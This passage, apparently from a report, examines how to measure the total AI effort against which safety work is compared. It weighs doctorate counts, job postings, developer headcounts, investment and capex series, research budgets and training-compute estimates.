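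Counts based on wide definitions grow slowly. The number of all mathematics and computer science doctorates rose 2.9% a year between 2014 and 2022, while the estimated number of AI doctorates rose about 26% a year between 2020 and 2023. When students move from databases to machine learning, the narrow count rises but the wide one doesn't change. Someone using the 4,854 figure as a denominator would conclude that safety is growing much faster than AI, mostly because that figure doesn't change when people move into AI from neighbouring fields.

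### Doctorates run years behind

The number of doctorates responds slowly to events. The median computer scientist who finished a doctorate in 2023 had started graduate school seven years earlier, according to the National Academies, which expect any extra students admitted in 2024 to graduate around 2029–30. Most people who earned doctorates between 2022 and 2025 therefore started before 2021, and ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Safety organisations can hire an experienced engineer in a few weeks, so a ratio of safety staff to new doctorates over those years compares hiring after ChatGPT with admissions decisions from before it.

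New computer science doctoral enrolments in the fixed group peaked at 1,714 in 2021 and were 1,446 in 2025, 15% fewer than in 2024. The Computing Research Association expects the decline to reduce the number of doctorates awarded in the early 2030s. If safety hiring stayed level until then, the ratio of safety staff to new doctorates would rise because universities admitted fewer students in 2025. The association also thinks the number of doctorates awarded in 2025 may be close to the peak, but the record 2021 intake would normally graduate between 2026 and 2028, so one or two more records are possible.

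The fall in enrolments does not seem to come from a lack of interest. Applications to the fixed group rose 78%, from about 19,900 in 2022 to 35,500 in 2025, though some of the increase may come from students applying to more places. Even so, the National Academies found that departments would admit more students if they had the money and staff to train them. The number of doctorates depends heavily on what universities could afford several years earlier.

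Doctorates awarded are also a flow. The number of enrolled doctoral students, a stock, grew 25% in the fixed group between 2020 and 2025, from 8,059 to 10,056. That is half the growth in degrees awarded. Counting doctoral students as part of the research workforce would therefore give a slower-growing denominator from the same survey.

All of these series leave out most of the world. The Council of Economic Advisers found that China awards more AI-relevant doctorates than the United States and that the number is growing faster there, so American figures probably understate global growth. The American figures are also far smaller than the usual estimates of the field's size. American universities awarded 23,256 doctorates in computer and information sciences from 2012 to 2022. Even if all of those graduates had gone into AI, they would make up less than a quarter of the 100,000 capabilities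 researchers that Todd estimated for 2022.

### Most of them go to industry

Many of the researchers missing from the doctorate count trained abroad or never did a PhD, and others left one early. Sternlicht's article mentions a star student at the University of Chicago who dropped out of the doctoral programme for a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance. That student became a professional AI worker but will never appear in a count of doctorates. More students have a reason to leave when the job market is strong, so the count can understate growth just when the field is growing fastest.

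Those who do finish mostly go to companies. In 2025 industry hired 61.4% of the fixed group's new American computing doctorates whose first job was known, and academia hired 33.1%. Industry's share varies considerably from year to year and was 54.8% in 2024. Across all respondents, the survey has no employment information for more than a quarter of the graduates. Among AI specialists, the shift toward industry has been large. Stanford HAI found that in 2011 industry and academia each hired about 41% of new AI PhDs. By 2023 the private sector was hiring 70% of "AI-relevant" doctorates, according to Sternlicht, although that category may be wider than AI PhDs.

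A denominator drawn from universities therefore misses most AI research staff, who now work in industry. An employment count would include them, but nobody has published a good one.

### Job postings, hiring rates and LinkedIn profiles

The three main measures of AI employment in the jobs section of the 2026 AI Index are all shares or rates rather than numbers of people.

Stanford HAI reports the percentage of job postings that ask for at least one AI skill, using data from Lightcast, a company that collects job advertisements. In 2025 this was 4.69% in Singapore, 2.56% in the United States, 1.93% in the United Kingdom and 1.13% in Germany. California had 170,881 AI postings, 17.18% of the US total, which implies about 995,000 nationwide.

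Job postings measure what employers say they want. A company can advertise a job and never fill it, or fill one without advertising it. Sternlicht's article describes Google inviting a PhD student to its campus and scheduling him to talk with its co-founder and its chief executive. This kind of recruitment doesn't require an advertisement, so postings probably miss many of the top researchers.

Job postings also grow much faster than the supply of doctorates. The Council of Economic Advisers found that postings for AI software jobs grew an average of 31.7% a year from 2015 to 2022, while software-relevant doctorates grew 2.9%. The 31.7% looks too high, though. At that rate, postings would have grown nearly sevenfold in seven years, but the council also reports that listings asking for AI skills rose only 257% from 2015 to 2023, or about 17% a year. Either postings roughly halved in 2023,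 or the 31.7% is a simple average of yearly rates, which exaggerates growth when the rates swing widely.

LinkedIn's relative AI hiring rate compares growth in AI hiring with growth in all hiring. In 2025 it was about 9% in the United States and 31.7% in Indonesia, and it was negative in Sweden. The rate can be positive even when AI hiring falls, for example if AI hiring falls by 10% in a country where all hiring falls by 20%.

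AI talent concentration, the percentage of LinkedIn members who count as AI talent, is the closest of the three measures to a stock of workers. Israel had the highest in 2025 at 2.1%, followed by Singapore at 1.8%. Stanford HAI states that concentration rose by at least 75% between 2019 and 2025 in every country in the sample, but the chart behind this claim shows only the fifteen fastest-growing countries, so the rest probably grew less. A rise of 75% in six years is about 10% a year, and even the United Arab Emirates, which grew fastest at 121%, averaged only about 14% a year.

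In the United States, AI skills appear in 2.56% of job postings, but only 1.12% of men and 0.59% of women on LinkedIn count as AI talent. Employers may be asking for skills that few people have, or they may be mentioning AI in advertisements for jobs whose current holders wouldn't describe themselves as AI workers.

### Staff at the leading developers

A much narrower count would include only people at the companies that build the most advanced models. Olson's 2026 column gives a combined total of more than 11,000 employees for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The only figures for change over time are scattered ones for OpenAI. The LessWrong commenter gave about 300 employees for 2021 and 3,000 for 2025, and Aschenbrenner gave about 400 for 2023. If all three are right, OpenAI grew by about a third from 2021 to 2023 and more than sevenfold from 2023 to 2025.

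These totals cover the whole company. ChatGPT turned OpenAI from a research laboratory into a business with hundreds of millions of users, which needs lawyers, salespeople and support staff. If a company grows from 300 employees, including 200 researchers, to 3,000, including 1,000 researchers, its total staff grows tenfold and its research staff fivefold. Counting all employees or only researchers also changes the safety share. Olson's 3.4% is a share of all employees at the four companies. If, hypothetically, 40% of them were researchers, the safety staff she counted would equal 8.5% of the research workforce.

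The worldwide totals from Todd and Aschenbrenner are even rougher. Both are guesses of around 100,000, made a year apart, so comparing them doesn't measure growth.

### Where the AI workforce ends

The job postings show how much the total depends on which skills count. The table gives the percentage of all American postings in 2025 that mention each group of skills, with approximate counts calculated from the national total. One posting can appear in several rows.

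| Skill in the posting | Share of all US postings | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI skill | 2.56% | 995,000 |
| Machine learning | 0.99% | 385,000 |
| Generative AI | 0.41% | 159,000 |
| Neural networks | 0.20% | 78,000 |
| AI ethics, governance and regulation | 0.05% | 19,000 |

The number of postings falls by more than 90% between "any AI skill" and "neural networks". Most of the jobs in the top row have little to do with AI research, since only about 259,000 of the 995,000 AI postings list Python, the programming language used in nearly all machine-learning research.

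This data can also give a true share, as in the last row, where postings that mention AI ethics, governance or regulation are about 2% of all AI postings. This share would be a poor measure of safety as McAleese understands it, because many of these jobs probably involve legal compliance, such as checking that a bank's software follows the law. Its advantage is that Lightcast collects the data every year.

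The right boundary depends on what the denominator is for. Someone estimating how many people could move into technical safety research needs a count near the neural-network row. A government estimating how many people work with AI systems that might need oversight could reasonably use the top row. All these headcounts leave out the research that AI agents now do.

### Old jobs with new names

Another problem with a wide boundary is that people can cross it without changing jobs. Suppose 50 of a city's 1,000 programmers build machine-learning models, and 2 of those 50 work on safety. Over the next year nobody is hired or fired, but 100 of the other programmers add "generative AI" to their profiles because recruiters search for it. The measured AI workforce rises from 50 to 150, and the safety share falls from 4% to 1.3%.

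Nobody seems to have measured how much of the growth in AI employment comes from relabelling, but job postings show signs of it. Between 2024 and 2025 the share of postings that mention AI skills rose 93% in real estate and 83% in wholesale trade, industries that presumably do little machine-learning research. Stanford HAI's data count ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot as AI skills, so an advertisement for an office administrator who can use them may count as demand for AI talent.

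Some of this is a real change in what people do. A programmer who now spends the day supervising coding agents does work with AI, but is no more able to run an alignment experiment than before, so the new label still inflates a count of potential safety researchers.

A fixed list of narrow skills would exclude the estate agents, but it would go out of date. American postings that mention "agentic AI" rose from 151 in 2024 to 16,541 in 2025, while those that mention "conversational AI" rose only 28%. Some of the new postings are surely for people who would have built chatbots a year earlier. A list fixed in 2024 without "agentic AI" would miss some of these postings and understate growth, while a list updated every year would count some old jobs as new ones.

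## Counting money: investment, capital spending and research budgets

Even a perfect count of AI workers leaves out the machines they use. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* cites the company's stock-market filing for a headcount of about 5,300 at the end of September. Dividing the 2026 spending by that headcount gives roughly $1.7 million of computing per employee in six months.

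Money is useful as a denominator because it puts different inputs in one unit. An analyst can add what a company spends on hiring a researcher, renting a cluster of chips and buying the rights to a newspaper's archive as training data. Spending also shows how much a society commits to AI. If a country spends three times as much on AI as it did three years earlier, its commitment has tripled, even if the number of researchers has hardly changed.

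The main weakness of money as a measure is that prices change. Suppose a company employs 100 researchers at $300,000 each, and rival offers force it to double their pay. Its AI spending rises by $30 million a year, but the same people are doing the same work.

### Four sums that people call AI spending

- Private investment: money that venture capital and private equity firms put into AI companies. Stanford's AI Index includes companies that have received more than $1.5 million since 2013.
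- Corporate investment: private investment plus mergers and acquisitions, purchases of minority stakes, and public offerings of shares.
- Capital expenditure (capex): for the big cloud companies, mostly spending on chips and data centres.
- Research and development (R&D) spending: what AI developers pay for the staff and computing that go into creating and studying models.

Figures for private and corporate investment cover money passing between investors and companies, while figures for capital spending and R&D cover what companies spend, whether the money came from investors, lenders or customers.

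### Investment in AI companies

Stanford HAI takes its investment figures from a database of deals that the data company Quid maintains. The table gives the series from the 2026 edition, in billions of dollars.

| Year | Private investment | Change | Corporate investment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 145.4 | | 360.7 | |
| 2022 | 113.0 | −22% | 253.3 | −30% |
| 2023 | 104.3 | −8% | 201.0 | −21% |
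| 2024 | 151.5 | +45% | 253.0 | +26% |
| 2025 | 344.7 | +128% | 581.7 | +130% |

The values for 2021 to 2023 appear only as labels on a chart, but the growth rates in Stanford HAI's text match the last two rows. Anyone who extends the table should replace every row with figures from the newer edition, because Quid may learn of a 2022 deal years later. Dividing a new edition's 2025 figure by an old edition's 2022 figure would then overstate growth.

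The growth multiple depends heavily on the starting year. Private investment in 2025 was 2.4 times its 2021 level, 3.1 times its 2022 level and 3.3 times its 2023 level. For corporate investment the multiples are 1.6, 2.3 and 2.9. Both series fell for two years after 2021, although NeurIPS registrations rose 6% in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Corporate investment fell by 44% over those two years, but the effort going into AI is unlikely to have shrunk that much. Our World in Data's *Global corporate investment in AI* (2026) warns that interest rates and investor sentiment can move the series for reasons unrelated to AI. A ratio of safety staff to investment would have risen in 2022 and 2023 partly because borrowing became more expensive.

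Our World in Data also adjusts the series for inflation, using the US consumer price index. Consumer prices rose by roughly a tenth between 2022 and 2025, so the adjustment lowers the multiple for private investment from 3.1 to about 2.8. The adjusted figures measure how much other consumption investors gave up, but they don't measure how much AI the money bought, because the price of computing fell while most other prices rose.

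A single deal can also distort a year's total. OpenAI announced a $40 billion round in March 2025, equal to 12% of that year's private investment. Without it, private investment in 2025 would be 2.7 times the 2022 level instead of 3.1 times. Quid recorded 5,505 private investment deals in 2025, of which only 28 exceeded $1 billion and more than 80% were below $50 million. The number of deals grew 56% that year, while the money invested grew 128%. A funder who wants to know how many organizations are building AI might prefer to count deals or newly funded companies, which rose 71% to 3,499.

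Corporate investment has a further problem, because $214 billion of the 2025 total is mergers and acquisitions. If investors put $50 million into a start-up and a larger company later buys it for $500 million, the series records $550 million. The start-up had only $50 million to spend on AI, and the $500 million went to its previous owners. They may spend that money outside the field, or they may invest it in another AI company, in which case the series counts it again. The series may also leave out some deals that move researchers between companies. In July 2025 Google hired key staff from the coding start-up Windsurf and paid $2.4 billion in licence fees without buying the company, an arrangement that fits none of the four categories neatly.

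Private investment is therefore the better of the two for this purpose, though it still covers much more than the development of advanced models. The 2025 figure includes about $12 billion for medical and healthcare companies and $4 billion for retail. Stanford HAI's closest category to model development is "AI infrastructure/models/research/governance", which received $143 billion, or 42% of the total, and has grown faster than any other category in recent years. Using that category alone would make AI appear to be growing even faster. It would also combine companies that sell AI governance tools with the companies those tools are meant to help govern.

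### What the deals leave out

The Quid figures cover only privately held companies. According to Our World in Data, they exclude publicly traded firms, companies' internal research, capital spending and public funding. Google's spending on its own Gemini models is therefore missing. But McAleese's headcount includes Google DeepMind's safety researchers, so dividing it by private investment counts those researchers in the numerator while leaving their employer's spending out of the denominator.

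The boundary will soon exclude more of the field. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company submits before selling shares to the public. The sale would count as corporate investment and probably cause a spike in that series. Afterwards, as a listed company, Anthropic would disappear from the data even if it doubled its research.

Companies that earn enough from customers can also grow without new investors. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, nearly twice its computing bill. Revenue can pay for research just as venture capital does, but investment series don't include it.

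Chinese state funding is the largest known gap. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that government guidance funds, through which the Chinese state invests in favoured industries, put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Private investment in Chinese AI companies came to $132 billion from 2013 to 2025. The state total has no yearly breakdown, so it cannot be added directly to the table. If state funding grew more slowly than American venture capital, including it would lower the growth multiple. That is plausible, since the United States received $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025, 83% of the world total.

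American public funding for AI is much smaller than private investment. Stanford HAI estimates that federal grants, contracts and similar agreements totalled $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024. The yearly amount rose from about $4.0 billion in 2022 to $5.9 billion in 2024, when American private investment was about $110 billion. The European total for the same twelve years, $3.7 billion, covers contracts but not grants, so it can't be compared directly with the American total.

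### Capex of the cloud companies

Capex covers the listed companies that the investment series misses. Most analysts follow the "big four" (Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet), and some add Oracle. The table compares two published totals for 2022 and 2025. I subtracted Oracle's spending from the first to get the figures for four companies.

| Source | Companies | 2022 ($ billion) | 2025 ($ billion) | Growth multiple |
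|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the Cloud | Five, with Oracle | 158 | 411 | 2.6 |
| Compare the Cloud, less Oracle | Four | 151 | 376 | 2.5 |
| Voronoi | Five, with Oracle | 162 | 448 | 2.8 |

The first total comes from Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022*, which reports figures from the investing platform BestBrokers. The second comes from Voronoi's *Big Tech AI Spending Over Time*. The totals differ by $37 billion in 2025, and Microsoft accounts for most of the difference in growth. Its capex rose by $58 billion between 2022 and 2025 in the BestBrokers figures and by $80 billion in Voronoi's.

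The likely reason is finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, notes that some companies include these leases when they announce capex and others don't. Epoch AI avoids this inconsistency by using the companies' regulatory filings. For each of the five companies, it adds cash payments for property and equipment to the value of new finance leases.

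Epoch AI's headline figure, a fourfold rise, is higher than the 2.8 multiple probably because the two compare different periods. According to Voronoi, the five companies spent $141 billion in the last quarter of 2025. That is 3.5 times the average quarter of 2022, while spending for all of 2025 was only 2.8 times the 2022 total. When spending rises within each year, comparing single quarters gives a larger multiple than comparing annual totals.

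Stanford HAI states that Google reported more than $150 billion of capex in 2025, which is probably a mistake. BestBrokers gives $91 billion for Alphabet, and Voronoi's figure for the increase since 2022 implies almost the same level.

Plans for 2026 have changed during the year. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks the guidance that the big four give their shareholders.

| Company | Guidance in January ($ billion) | July | October |
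|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The four companies' capital spending exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which Fitzgerald puts at 84% of their total for all of 2024. That implies about $250 billion for 2024, so their capital spending will nearly triple from 2024 to 2026 if they meet their plans. An analyst who used the January guidance would have underestimated 2026 spending by more than a tenth.

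A newspaper total for "five tech giants" also needs checking, because the five companies can differ. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reports that five companies will spend up to $828 billion this year. The fifth is almost certainly SpaceX, not Oracle, because Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that SpaceX plans to spend $88.1 billion, and adding this to the $740 billion at the top of the big four's range gives $828.1 billion. Comparing that total with Voronoi's $448 billion for 2025 would show growth of 85%, but some of that growth would come from counting SpaceX ($88 billion of capex) in place of Oracle ($35 billion).

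Capital spending is also a flawed measure of AI effort because it covers everything the companies build, including Amazon's warehouses and the servers that host ordinary websites. Companies also use their AI chips much of the time to answer customers' questions. If chatbot use doubles, cloud companies need more chips even if nobody does more research.

Companies also pay for data centres before researchers can use them, and the chips then run for several years. Anthropic told investors that it buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Capital spending in 2025 therefore partly measures AI work in 2026 and 2027, and dividing the 2025 safety headcount by it compares people already at work with some machines that have not yet arrived.

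### One dollar in three places

Adding these measures together to fill the gaps in each would count many dollars more than once, because AI developers spend much of their investors' money on cloud services. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO*, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over the next decade.

Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion in an AI developer. The developer pays $800 million of it back for computing, and the cloud company spends $700 million of that on chips. An analyst who adds private investment, the developer's spending and the cloud company's capex gets $2.5 billion, though the original investment was only $1 billion. The amounts are large in practice. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's total costs for 2025 at $34 billion and says OpenAI paid close to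 half of that to Microsoft. The figures come from an audited statement made public by the press, so they are weaker evidence than a regulatory filing.

Investment is also recorded in a different year from the spending it pays for. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, as thezvi quotes from the filing, and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, by Muppidi and Hirsch, gives nearly the same figure for the company's holdings. Anthropic had spent more than the $9.4 billion difference, since revenue covered part of its costs, but most of the money from investors was still unspent. A denominator based on private investment would count all the money raised as AI effort in the years when the funding rounds closed.

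Multi-year commitments are even larger. Anthropic's contracts for computing could total up to $807 billion, according to a New York Times tally that Muppidi and Hirsch report. Some of these contracts run until 2036, and Anthropic can cancel others at 90 days' notice. The headline figures for such contracts, and for the "$500 billion" Stargate data-centre project, cover what companies may pay over many years. Comparing these figures with one year of safety funding would make the ratio look several times worse than it is.

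### Research budgets

R&D spending is the closest of the four measures to what people usually mean by work on AI capabilities. It leaves out the cost of serving customers, and it doesn't depend on whether the money came from a venture fund or a subscription. But few companies publish it in a usable form.

Anthropic's filing gives the best recent view. The table shows the company's computing costs for the first half of each year. The cost of serving paying customers comes from the filing, and Tom's Hardware estimated the rest by assuming the highest plausible cost for free users.

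| Use of computing | First half of 2025 ($ billion) | First half of 2026 ($ billion) | Growth multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| All uses | 2.33 | 8.95 | 3.8 |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 | 2.3 |
| Free access, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 | 5.4 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 | 4.9 |

Anthropic's research computing grew about fivefold in a year while the cost of serving its customers little more than doubled, so a denominator that combines them would understate the growth in research. The research figure includes Anthropic staff using Claude for their work, some of which has nothing to do with research. Anthropic also runs its chips as a shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides their cost between training, research and serving customers. It could change the apparent size of its research budget by changing the way it divides that cost.

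OpenAI spent about $8 billion on computing for research and about the same on computing for customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI estimates that Stanford HAI reproduces. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $23 billion on computing that year, and the capital spending of the five large cloud companies was 18 to 19 times that amount. The gap is partly due to accounting, because the developers mostly rent chips while the cloud companies record the full purchase price. Even so, a denominator based on capital spending covers a much larger activity than research at the leading developers.

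No public series adds up AI research budgets worldwide. Large listed companies generally report one R&D figure for the whole business, so Alphabet's total combines spending on Gemini with spending on phones, maps and self-driving cars. Chinese developers publish even less. Analysts have to estimate the trend in research spending from a few companies over a few years, and the companies with the best data are also among the fastest-growing.

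### Dollars spent on safety

A true share of any of these sums needs a numerator in dollars that is itself part of the total.

Philanthropic funding is the easiest numerator to find, because foundations tend to publish their grants. A philanthropic total covers grants to independent research groups, university laboratories and training programmes such as MATS. It omits company employees, including the 373 safety staff Olson counted at four developers, and taxpayer-funded government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

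A philanthropic total can therefore fall even when safety work is growing. Suppose a foundation pays 50 safety researchers $200,000 a year each, and 20 of them take similar jobs at an AI company. Philanthropic funding falls 40%, from $10 million to $6 million a year, but 50 people still work on safety. Philanthropic funding can also rise with no change in the number of researchers, when a company closes a safety team and a foundation hires its members.

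Grant totals also have some of the same problems as investment totals. A three-year grant of $9 million looks like a large one-off increase if the analyst counts it all in the year it was announced. If a foundation gives $5 million to a fund that makes smaller grants of its own, counting both the original grant and the fund's grants gives a total of $10 million.

Dividing even an accurate total by private investment would give a ratio, not a share, although both amounts are in dollars. A foundation's grant to a non-profit laboratory isn't an investment in a company, so it doesn't appear in Quid's database.

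Developers' internal spending on safety is harder to find and may well be the larger part. Tom's Hardware divides Anthropic's costs into serving customers, R&D, and sales and marketing. Safety research falls within R&D, along with all other work to improve the models. An outsider can estimate safety salaries by counting safety staff, but that doesn't give the cost of the chips they use, which are shared with other teams.

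AI companies would have trouble agreeing on one number for their safety spending. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion training a model, $50 million teaching it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and $10 million studying its internal workings. The $10 million is clearly safety research. The $50 million also makes the product easier to sell, so a strict analyst might leave it out. The company could also count part of the $1 billion, arguing that its safety team couldn't study advanced models unless it trained one. The safety budget is anywhere from $10 million to several hundred million dollars, depending on the counting rule.

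Counting publications avoids the need for company accounts. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorted the safety papers of companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by topic. It found nine on safety evaluations, three on honest AI, two on safety by design and none on safety when several AI systems interact. These counts help funders see which topics companies neglect. According to the review, funders who ignore what companies are likely to do could waste money duplicating it. But the count doesn't measure research spending, because companies don't publish everything and a paper that took two people a month counts the same as one that used thousands of chips.

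### The call for a third of research budgets

The best-known target for safety spending is a share of R&D. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), the machine learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors, including legal scholars and social scientists, asked "major tech companies and public funders" to give at least one-third of their AI R&D budget to safety and ethical use. *Science* published the paper in May 2024.

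The request for a third of research budgets uses a denominator that its recipients can control. A company's managers decide how to divide its research budget, and a public funder decides which grants to make. Nobody decides how to divide world private investment, which is the sum of thousands of separate deals. Investment also pays for sales teams and customer service, so a third of it would be an odd amount to ask of a research department. Capital spending is just as poor a basis, since a third of what the big four plan to spend in 2026 would be about $240 billion.

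| Denominator | Amount | One-third |
|---|---|---|
| US federal AI spending, 2024 | $5.9 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Anthropic's computing for research and internal use, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | at least $2.0 billion |
| World private investment in AI, 2025 | $344.7 billion | $115 billion |
| Big-four capex plans, 2026 | $720–740 billion | $240–247 billion |

Only the first two amounts are near what the proposal covers, though federal spending includes contracts to use AI as well as research on it, and the Anthropic figure omits salaries. Still, they give the order of magnitude a funder or developer would have to consider.

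Bengio and colleagues described spending a third of a research budget on safety as comparable to the funding for AI capabilities. That is true only if a good part of the budget goes to neither. If a $9 billion budget gives $3 billion to safety and the other $6 billion to capabilities, safety gets half as much. The two are equal only if half of that $6 billion goes to something else, such as adapting models to particular products.

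The proposal doesn't settle whether the R&D budget includes computing, and for the leading developers this may matter more than the fraction chosen. Take a developer that pays its researchers $1 billion a year and spends $3 billion on computing for them. A third of its payroll is $333 million, but a third of the full budget is $1.33 billion, more than the entire payroll. To reach the larger figure, it would have to give safety teams a great deal of computing. Some safety research can use it, such as testing large models or training them in new ways. But Bengio and colleagues argued that the hardest safety problems can't be solved just by adding computing power, so they may not have wanted a target that a company could meet mainly by buying chips.

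The proposal also defines safety much more broadly than McAleese does, including honesty, robustness, interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities and defences against misuse, as well as work to reduce bias and represent the values of different populations. A company could come much closer to a third under this definition than under one limited to preventing catastrophe.

As evidence of how far the field was from the target, the paper cited an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are on safety. This is a share of papers, while the target is a share of money. A company could publish little on safety and still spend heavily on it, or publish many cheap safety papers. If a company raised the safety share of its papers from 2% to 33%, it would have met the target only if its safety papers cost as much as its other papers. Nobody outside the company could check whether they did.

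## Counting compute: training runs and installed chips

An Nvidia H100 chip on a one-year contract rented for about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 through 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A $3 million budget therefore bought a million chip-hours at the earlier price and almost 1.4 million at $2.20. A developer with a flat budget would show no growth in spending but could train its models with over a third more computing power.

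Counting the computing power itself, or compute, avoids this problem, and pay rises for researchers and jumps in company valuations don't affect it either. Chips are physical objects that draw electricity, so analysts can check a developer's claims against its power supply and satellite images of its data centres. Compute is also more closely related to results than money or headcount is. Models have improved fairly regularly as developers trained them with more compute and data, a pattern that researchers call scaling laws.

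The connection is loose, though. Stanford HAI points to Olmo 3.1 Think, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) than xAI's Grok 4 but gets comparable results on several benchmarks because its training data was carefully selected and cleaned. Developers can also save compute by training on the output of a rival's model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) cites Anthropic's claim that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose.

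Analysts measure compute in three main ways: the number of operations in the largest training run, the capacity of all installed AI chips, and the compute that developers use for research rather than for serving customers. These measures can move in different directions in the same year.

### Estimating the largest run

The compute of a training run is the total number of additions and multiplications it takes, in floating-point operations (FLOP). Few developers publish the number, so Epoch AI estimates it. When it knows what hardware the developer used, it multiplies:

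FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second of each chip × seconds of training × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data from memory or from other chips. An H100 peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the number format that Denain and Wu use. If 10,000 of them run for 100 days at 30% utilisation, the run uses about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

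When the model's design and training data are public, Epoch AI can count the operations instead. For a standard language model, a good approximation is:

FLOP = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for those only the active part counts.)

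If neither method works, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. Such an estimate can't be used as evidence that capability follows compute, because it already assumes that.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It estimates 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 3 and about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, both released in 2025. Across more models and a longer period, it finds that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year.

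These three models show how much the growth rate depends on the end point. Grok 3 came out 23 months after GPT-4 with 23 times the compute, a growth rate of a little over fivefold a year. Grok 4 followed five months later with hardly more compute, so the rate from GPT-4 to Grok 4 is only about fourfold a year. Over three years, fivefold annual growth multiplies compute by 125, and fourfold growth multiplies it by 64.

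The individual estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 30% utilisation, that gives between 9 × 10²⁵ and 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a 4.6-fold range, nearly as large as a year of growth at the fivefold rate. For OpenAI's video model Sora Turbo, the range is 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

### One project, not a field

Even a perfect estimate of the largest training run would cover only one project. Suppose a developer trains five models in one year with 10²⁵ FLOP each, then uses the same total on one model the next year. Its largest run grows fivefold while its total training compute stays the same.

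The run that produces a released model is also a small part of what a developer spends on research. Denain and Wu compared the two for OpenAI in 2024 and for MiniMax and Z.ai, Chinese developers that disclosed their research computing when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The final runs made up 9.6% of the research computing bill at OpenAI (about $500 million of $5 billion), 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to uses such as experiments, generating synthetic training data, and models the companies never released.

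MiniMax's higher figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu could only place its training cost between $5 million and $51 million, and without it MiniMax's figure drops to about 12%. All three percentages are shares of spending. Final runs probably make up a larger share of the operations performed, because they keep chips busier than experiments do.

OpenAI's 2025 models show that the largest training run can be a misleading measure of a developer's effort. Epoch AI concluded that the final run for GPT-5 probably used less compute than the final run for GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. It also thought OpenAI had probably used more compute on GPT-5 in total, because the company's spending on research computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Measuring OpenAI by its newest flagship's final run would therefore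 have shown a decline in a year when its research computing grew by more than half.

The company with the largest training run may not have the most compute. Grok 4 had the largest run of the models above, but xAI (now SpaceXAI) probably had the least compute of the five leading developers at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). xAI had about 615,000 H100-equivalents, compared with OpenAI's 1.74 million. Epoch AI says a developer with one million could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. If ten more companies each trained a model as large as Grok 4, the field's compute would rise substantially, but the size of the largest run would not change.

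The measure has weakened since 2025 because the companies with the largest models publish less about them. Epoch AI's formulas need parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times, but Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose these for several of their most resource-intensive models. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, probably because the developers of larger models have stopped reporting them.

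Developers' growing use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score, also makes training compute harder to estimate. It keeps chips much less busy than ordinary training on text, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5–20% in the body of their article and 1–10% in its appendix. For a run that is mostly reinforcement learning, switching ranges could change the estimated FLOP severalfold.

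### All the chips in the world

A count of installed chips covers every developer and doesn't depend on what developers say about particular models. Unlike capital spending, it also leaves out warehouses and office buildings. Stanford HAI publishes a series, built on Epoch AI's data, that covers chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

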